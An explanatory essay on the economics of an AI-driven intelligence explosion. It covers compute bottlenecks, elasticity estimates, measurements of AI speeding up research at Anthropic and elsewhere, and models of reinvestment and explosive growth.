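Suppose a developer has 10,000 GPUs for experiments. If it employs 1,000 people, each gets 10 GPUs. If a million AI researchers share the same GPUs, each gets a hundredth of a GPU, or about 14 minutes a day on one.

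The AI researchers also need chips to run on. At 30 GPUs per copy, as in the earlier examples, each extra AI researcher runs on as many chips as three people use for their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model of automated research, leaves to future work the question of how a developer should divide its compute among these uses.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson states the objection and tries to answer it. His sceptic accepts that a huge number of AI researchers would make better use of the chips, but only up to a point. After that, the sceptic argues, progress would slow because later ideas are harder to find and take more experiments.

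### One formula for two inputs

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. Some replacement is clearly possible, since a researcher who thinks harder may learn as much from one experiment as a careless one learns from ten. Write *K* for experiment compute, *L* for research labour and γ for the weight on compute. The standard formula is

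research effort = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Effort from 100 times the labour | From a million times | Ceiling |
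|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The parallel penalty reduces the gains further. The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. At a σ of 0.83, raising γ from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

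A developer near the ceiling can move chips from running copies to running experiments, but the gain is limited. If half its research chips were already running experiments, moving the rest would at most double the ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive when progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, λ has to be greater than β, as it does without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ has to be greater than β, so with equal weights *r* has to be above 2 instead of 1. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

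A σ below 1 still allows a large temporary speed-up. At 0.83, research effort can rise almost 32-fold before extra labour stops helping.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

The method estimates σ from how companies changed the amount of compute they use per researcher as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Suppose the relative price of compute halves. If σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute relative to wages will double. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and its relative spending on compute will fall by about 30%.

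In the baseline specification, where the inputs are labour and raw compute, σ is 2.58. At that value, labour can easily replace compute, so a shortage of compute for experiments would hardly limit the gains.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Larger models may need larger experiments, because small ones can be misleading. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

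The same facts can give both answers. Suppose that over several years compute halves in price relative to wages, while the size of a company's training runs and its research compute per employee both grow tenfold. If the input is raw compute, its use per employee rises tenfold as its price halves, so σ is about 3.3. If the input is frontier experiments, each one costs five times as much relative to wages, because it needs ten times the compute at half the price. The company still runs as many per employee as before, so σ is zero.

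The data behind both estimates are poor. The headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

The figures for research compute are the weakest. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in the second specification. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only headcount can change the ratio of research compute to staff, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices.

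Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues judged the findings inconclusive in September 2026 and listed no newer estimate.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the ratio of one to three. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used company accounts and estimates of training costs to calculate the share of research and development compute that goes into the final training runs of released models. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the company never releases. Epoch AI separately compared spending on research and development with the cost of running models.

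| Company | Share of compute spending on research and development | Share of that spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | – | 9.6% |
| Anthropic (2025) | 60% | – |
| MiniMax (mostly 2025) | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mostly early 2025) | 95% | 12.3% |

By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research compute as on final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. The Information may have counted some experiments as training, which would explain part of the gap. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and nobody has published figures for earlier years.

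The shares also differ greatly from Inference Magazine's rough guess of 60% for customers and 10% for experiments. At MiniMax, about 60% of compute spending went to research and development other than final training runs. But MiniMax and Z.ai are small Chinese companies with few paying customers, and the Anthropic figure relies on a projection made near the end of the year. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than calculations. Experiments often leave chips idle, so they probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending.

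None of these figures separates experiments from the AI agents that run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* likewise combines research, training and running models in its estimates for five leading developers. Individual projects give some idea of the split. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's speedrun tests, and the agents' tokens made up only 9% of the cost of the Athanor project.

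If those shares are typical, extra agents may not add much. If a developer has chosen the cheapest mix and spends 90% of its research budget on experiments, the weight on compute is 0.9. Having 100 times the labour then multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, even if σ is 1. But METR thought a different set-up would have cost much less, so these projects may have been far from the cheapest mix.

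### Ways around the limit

The low estimates of σ come mostly from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, who made an early version of the objection, cited 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought reports that economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

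Forethought thinks most of these ceilings are implausibly low for AI research. AI researchers can often learn from very small models, whereas a factory can't test a washing machine at a thousandth of its size. With abundant labour, researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make their code more efficient. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. These judgements rest partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could reply that the ceiling is that low.

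Economists also usually study changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress by a factor of 6.

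Labour and capital also replace each other more easily over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Forethought argues that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Its extreme example of labour replacing computing power is an unlimited number of AI researchers who do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. But this would take far more chips than running the experiment, so it would not help a developer that is short of chips.

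Forethought's last reply is that a developer needs only one workable route to improvement. If the need for large training experiments slows one kind of improvement, its researchers can work on better tools or data instead. Whether this is enough depends on how much improvement those routes can produce before they also need large experiments.

Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not hold back an explosion in its early stages. But those two values imply quite different gains. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises 32-fold at a σ of 1 and about 10-fold at 0.83. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 316 and 20. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

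Other forecasters also assume a σ close to 1. According to METR (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses something similar to the Cobb–Douglas function for labour and compute.

### Whether better software also means more experiments

Forethought has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on σ. Doubling software efficiency *A* lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and may also let it run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If it does, both inputs double, and so does research effort. The condition for acceleration is then the same as without experiments, even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

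This assumes that better software reduces the computing power needed for each experiment as fast as it reduces the computing power needed to run each copy. If the number of experiments grows only as *A*^0.5 and σ is below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits the rate of progress, and *r* has to be above 2.

The argument fails completely if the experiments have to be near the size of the largest models. Developers normally use better software to train more capable models instead of cheaper ones. The efficiency gain then applies equally to the experiments and to the training run they have to imitate, so Whitfill and Wu treat the number of frontier experiments as unchanged.

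A developer could avoid this limit by keeping its best model at the same level of ability for a while and using the computing power saved for experiments. It could also learn to extrapolate from smaller runs. If researchers can get the same information at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale instead of a thousandth, they can run ten times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to extrapolate stays constant, but AI researchers might improve it.

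Forethought also argues that frontier-scale experiments can't have been essential in the past. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This counts against a σ near zero, unless researchers meanwhile became better at extrapolating.

### What history implies

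Another argument against a low σ is that compute and labour have grown at very different rates. As a rough guess, the compute available for AI experiments grew 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. On these figures, compute per person grew at least 10,000-fold.

If σ were 0.7 and labour and compute had been in balance in 2012, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago. The first 100-fold increase in compute per person would have multiplied each person's output by 3.7, and the next 100-fold increase by only 1.3. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute as it got cheaper. But they have kept buying more of it, and their researchers still ask for more.

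One reply is that compute may have been very scarce in 2012, so the increase mostly relieved a shortage. If so, extra researchers would have been nearly useless at the time. The stronger reply is that the relevant measure is the number of frontier-scale experiments, which has not grown 100-million-fold and may have fallen. On this view, companies had to spend increasing amounts on compute just to avoid a bottleneck, which is consistent with a low σ.

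A thought experiment like SlowCorp challenges this version too. In it, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its researchers think ten times as slowly. If labour and frontier experiments could hardly substitute for each other, extra chips would be worth almost nothing to this company, because its researchers would already have more than they could use. But they could surely use more chips to search automatically through many model designs, or to run every test at full size.

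Companies choose how much of each input to buy. If σ is low, a sensible company hires only as many researchers as its experiments can keep busy, so it will always be near the point where extra labour stops helping. It would therefore not be a coincidence if that point were just above the amount of labour today's companies use.

In practice, the number of chips also grows. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. If progress depends on the total compute used for experiments, the ceiling on gains rises in proportion to that compute. If progress depends instead on how many experiments can be run at frontier scale, the ceiling rises only when research compute grows faster than the size of training runs.

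### Measuring σ directly

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose a randomised experiment that varies researchers' compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could also vary the amount of labour. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

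Managers' answers would have to be very precise to give a useful estimate of σ. With equal weights and no parallel penalty, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. Few managers could tell these increases apart, but when labour grows 100-fold, the same three values of σ give 2, 10 and 30 times the research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues add that using AI labour instead of human labour would make the randomised experiments cheaper. It would also let teams differ much more in size, because a developer can give one team 100 times as many agents as another but can't do the same with its staff.

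## How much AI labour speeds up AI development so far

Experiments like these would measure one part of the research loop. Whether the loop can sustain itself also depends on how much more research a developer gets from a better model, and how much that research improves the next model. AI companies published a lot of data on these questions in 2026, but most of it describes the start of the loop, where the gains look largest.

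### Three links and a threshold

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. A more capable model adds to research effort, which means the combined input of people, AI agents and experiments. More research effort improves the software faster, and better software makes the next model more capable. With all outside inputs fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

(effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of research effort on software) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

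Each effect is an elasticity. The second is the *r* of the growth equation, calculated for all research inputs together instead of labour alone. Software efficiency, staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume doubling software efficiency does the same.

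The first link is the least known, so they work out how strong it would have to be. When *r* is 1, the pace holds steady if research effort doubles each time software efficiency doubles. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the model's score, so the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least about 15% to research effort.

A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported getting about four times as much done with AI, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a 12-fold gain. Even 9% is probably too high, because the staff may have overestimated and their labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and the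 latest points have probably added more than the first.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop might already sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore also be growing faster than threefold, which would bring *r* back down.

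### More code and more finished tasks

The largest reported gains are in the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 figure by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing reports more than 45 times for the third quarter.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If code output were a good measure, its engineers would have become more than five times as productive between one quarter and the next.

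Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic would probably not have paid for that.

Finished tasks are a better measure. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results and may have missed some of the first copy's mistakes.

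OpenAI's agents did less well by a different measure, succeeding on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which was double the figure for March. Agents did much better at checking training runs than at complex coding, and Udinmwen gives a success rate of 79% for the checks.

Tasks that agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time. Anthropic estimates, using its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Under Amdahl's law, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast if that 26% took no time and AI made no difference to the rest. AI does help with the rest, so the true gain could be much larger, but it depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the 74% that people still lead.

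### What staff think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

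The poll compares productivity with the latest model to productivity with no AI, but the strength of the loop's first link depends on how much each new model adds to the one before. Even a perfectly accurate answer would therefore not measure it. Staff who are four times as productive as they would be without AI might have been twice as productive with the previous model, in which case the newest one has doubled their output, or 3.9 times as productive, in which case it has added very little.

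### Results of the research itself

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

People chose the goal and the scoring measure in advance, both in this test and in the experiment where nine copies of Claude recovered 97% of a performance gap. The method those copies found also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

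Anthropic tested judgement separately, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with what the researcher did. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

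The researchers had made a poor choice in every one of these cases, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The test might be more useful for comparing models, and the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that judgement is improving much more slowly than the ability to speed up a program. If judgement now limits research, the 52-fold result is a poor guide to the overall pace of research.

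### One laboratory's pace

The most direct evidence on the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

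METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

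In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the last two judgements to estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

| Measure at Anthropic | Date | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 times the 2024 level |
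| Code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Researchers' estimate of their own output | March 2026 | About 4 times the output without AI |
| Growth of capability scores | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Part of the faster progress due to AI | November 2026 | 1.7 times the historical rate |

The dates and baselines differ, but there are good reasons for the figures to shrink from researchers' output to software progress, and again from software progress to overall AI progress. Suppose researchers get four times as much done, labour makes up half of research input, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 1. Software then improves only twice as fast, because the number of chips for experiments hasn't changed. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, and growing compute for the other half,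 overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues therefore stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. On the same assumptions, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, and researchers would have to get almost six times as much done. In March, staff reported getting only about four times as much done. Newer models may have made up the difference by the autumn, labour may count for more than half of research input, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

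### How much weight the estimate can bear

Lifland and colleagues drew strong conclusions from the figure of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching it by November below 4%. They now expect that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the earliest comes from keeping only the runs of their existing model that match the 1.7. They say they published quickly and may have made errors, but think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

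The weakest input is METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in late 2025. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed. If AI accounts for only half, the figure falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

The doubling is also uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Applying the 80% to a speed-up of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

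A third doubt is whether the scores measure broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these, which matter to the rest of the economy, from narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms. AI research agents are best at problems with a clear score, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The scores might therefore rise quickly while models improve only slowly at choosing research directions or learning unfamiliar jobs, which might be enough for only a temporary burst of growth.

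Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction as METR's estimate. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

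By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. These judgements all depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

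The step from a faster pace to an explosion is the most doubtful. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but one year of data is hardly enough to distinguish a one-off doubling of the pace from the start of a lasting acceleration.

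### Signs of stronger feedback

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the pace of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback. The model in the paper has a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The hardening rate σ (not the elasticity of substitution) is how much harder the improvement makes the next one to find. When the expression combining these three terms is above 1, an improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and when it is below 1, the improvement's effect fades.

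Extra chips or staff speed up progress, but in the basic model they don't change this number. So the pace of progress is a worse test than whether each new model adds more to research than the one before, allowing for how much harder the research has become.

Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of the productivity gains from extra capability. A developer could run one by giving a new model to half of its researchers while the others kept the old one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so a 15% difference in total research effort between the two groups would put the loop at the threshold. The trial would have to be large to detect a difference that small, and it would have to last longer than a few days to measure research results instead of code. Repeating it with every new model would show whether the gain per point was rising.

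Lifland and colleagues think the speedup from AI labour must have risen recently. They extrapolate this rise to late 2027 if staff estimates are right, and to July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation until a year ago. A trial would replace the forecast's most important assumption with a measurement.

Spending data could provide an easier way to estimate this. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from older studies that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If the share is 10%, one point adds 1.5–3%. For one point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half. Nobody has published the share, although OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is rising quickly from a low level.

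A developer can also track χ, the share of gains that reach the next system. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, which would lower χ. Anthropic already uses Claude to review every proposed code change, and a retrospective test found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Burtsev points to proposals for tracking AI adoption across a company, how its researchers spend their time, and how AI help affects later progress.

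The time between one system and the next limits how fast strong feedback can take effect. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a round of six months, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 20% every six months, so it takes almost two years to double. Rounds half as long would halve the doubling time, so developers have another reason to publish the length of their rounds, as Ord proposes.

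Measurements at one company may still miss part of the feedback, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 even though each laboratory alone is well below it.

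## Reinvesting AI revenue in more computing power

Even if a developer's research loop is too weak to sustain itself, it can grow by selling AI labour and spending the earnings on compute. The developer can use the new compute to run more copies for customers and train better models, which bring in more revenue. Each round takes longer than a round of software research because it depends on customers, chip factories and power stations. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside software may take five to 20 years to have dramatic effects, instead of a few months.

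### A model of reinvestment

Let *K* be the developer's stock of compute, measured by what it cost. Suppose that it earns revenue of *b* × *K*^*a* a year, where *a* is the returns exponent with revenue as the output. The developer spends a share *s* of this revenue on new compute, and a share *d* of the existing compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Then

d*K*/d*t* = *s* × *b* × *K*^*a* − *d* × *K*

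Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *K* = *s* × *b* × *K*^(*a*−1) − *d*

If *a* is below 1, each extra dollar of compute earns less than the last, and growth slows until new purchases only replace old chips. If *a* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, so compute grows exponentially as long as reinvestment exceeds depreciation. If *a* is above 1, growth accelerates, but only if the developer is already large enough for reinvestment to exceed depreciation; a smaller developer's compute would shrink.

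The table uses invented numbers. At the start, each dollar of compute earns $2 a year, the developer spends half of that on more compute, and a quarter of the stock wears out each year.

| Time since the start | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 years | 5.7 times | 9.5 times | 28 times |
| 5 years | 13 times | 43 times | 14,000 times |
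| Long run | levels off at 1,024 times | exponential growth | infinite after 5.8 years |

After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart, and even the one that levels off does so only after compute has grown a thousandfold.

An exponent slightly below 1 also limits growth less if technology keeps improving. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do all human work but land is in fixed supply. If land receives 5% of income, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1% a year sustains growth of 20% a year. In today's economy, where capital receives about a third of income and the supply of labour does not grow with output, the same progress sustains only 1.5%.

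### What raises and lowers the exponent

If doubling the AI labour for sale lowers its price by 20%, revenue rises 1.6-fold, so *a* is about 0.68. If chip prices also rise by 20% each time the developer doubles its purchases, as in the earlier example, *a* falls to about 0.54.

Better models, by contrast, raise *a*. Under Epoch AI's argument about training, doubling compute might quadruple useful labour, because the developer would have twice as many copies of a better model. With the same price effects, *a* would be about 1.07. Whether the developer is above the threshold can therefore depend on whether customers will pay for the better model.

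New uses for AI can also give developers more revenue to spend on computing power. A company has a limited number of invoices to check, and once agents check them all, it will buy more of that labour only if the price falls a lot. If a new model can also negotiate with suppliers, the developer has another service to sell. Higher electricity prices, however, leave less revenue for buying chips.

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the price effect. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, a tenth of the increase that would have occurred without them. That loss is small, but rivals' price cuts could make it larger.

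### Two loops in one economy

The same feedback loop could operate across a whole economy. Firms can reinvest their output in more machines, but they can't use it to increase the human population. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard growth models generally produce explosive growth when firms can accumulate labour by reinvesting output, as they could with AI workers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological one, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

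A simplified version with one kind of product and one kind of research shows how the loops add up. Let *f* be the share of human work that AI takes over, in production and research alike, and let α be capital's present share of income. If output rises by 1%, reinvestment leads to a further rise of α + *f*(1 − α) per cent. The extra AI researchers add *r* × *f* per cent, where *r* is the returns to research. Growth accelerates if

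α + *f*(1 − α) + *r* × *f* > 1

With no automation, the left side is just α, or about a third, so growth is stable. With full automation, reinvestment alone raises the left side to 1, and any *r* above zero pushes it higher. If compute is fixed, the research loop alone needs an *r* above 1. If *r* is 0.3, roughly the figure Erdil and colleagues found for the American economy, AI has to take over about 69% of human work for the left side to reach 1.

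The threshold in the full model is much lower. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. One reason the threshold is lower is that ideas for better computer hardware have become harder to find, but much more slowly than ideas in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate.

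The best-known calculation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Output in this simulation reaches infinity within six years, but they warn that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to get there.

The low thresholds depend heavily on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that abundant AI labour in some tasks can always make up for scarce human labour in others. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks matter in reality, and that AI would have to take over new tasks fast enough to offset them. Nobody has a good empirical estimate of the combined condition, and Cunningham and colleagues list it as future work for their own model.

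### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study an economy with these bottlenecks, which they call weak links. Every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below 1. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks that make up a share *x* of GDP, while everything else stayed the same:

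GDP would rise by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − *x*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if σ is 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 2%. If AI did the same for cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 50%. The gain from cognitive work would be only 19% if σ were 0.3, the value in the March draft, but GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

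The full model includes reinvestment and new ideas, which this formula leaves out. In that model, if machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than at a constant growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

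The computer-industry case is far above the model's threshold for explosive growth, but growth still takes about 40 years to explode. So the two papers differ more on when growth could explode than on whether it could.

Much of the difference comes from how quickly machines take over the tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year in American business, and about 4% in the computer industry. In a critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

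Anthropic's own experience supports the critic's point about speed, as it estimates that the share of its research work that Claude leads has grown far faster than 4% a year. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and the weak links in the rest of the economy may be jobs like rewiring a house or looking after a confused patient at night.

### When physical work does not keep up

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models production as a combination of intelligence tasks, which can be done remotely, and physical tasks, which need a body or a machine in a particular place. For example, a brilliant recipe still needs a cook, and better teaching materials still need a teacher who can manage a class. If the two kinds of work complement each other, extra intelligence adds less and less to output while the amount of physical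 work stays the same.

The formula used earlier for labour and experiments, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, implies that no amount of intelligence could raise output more than fivefold.

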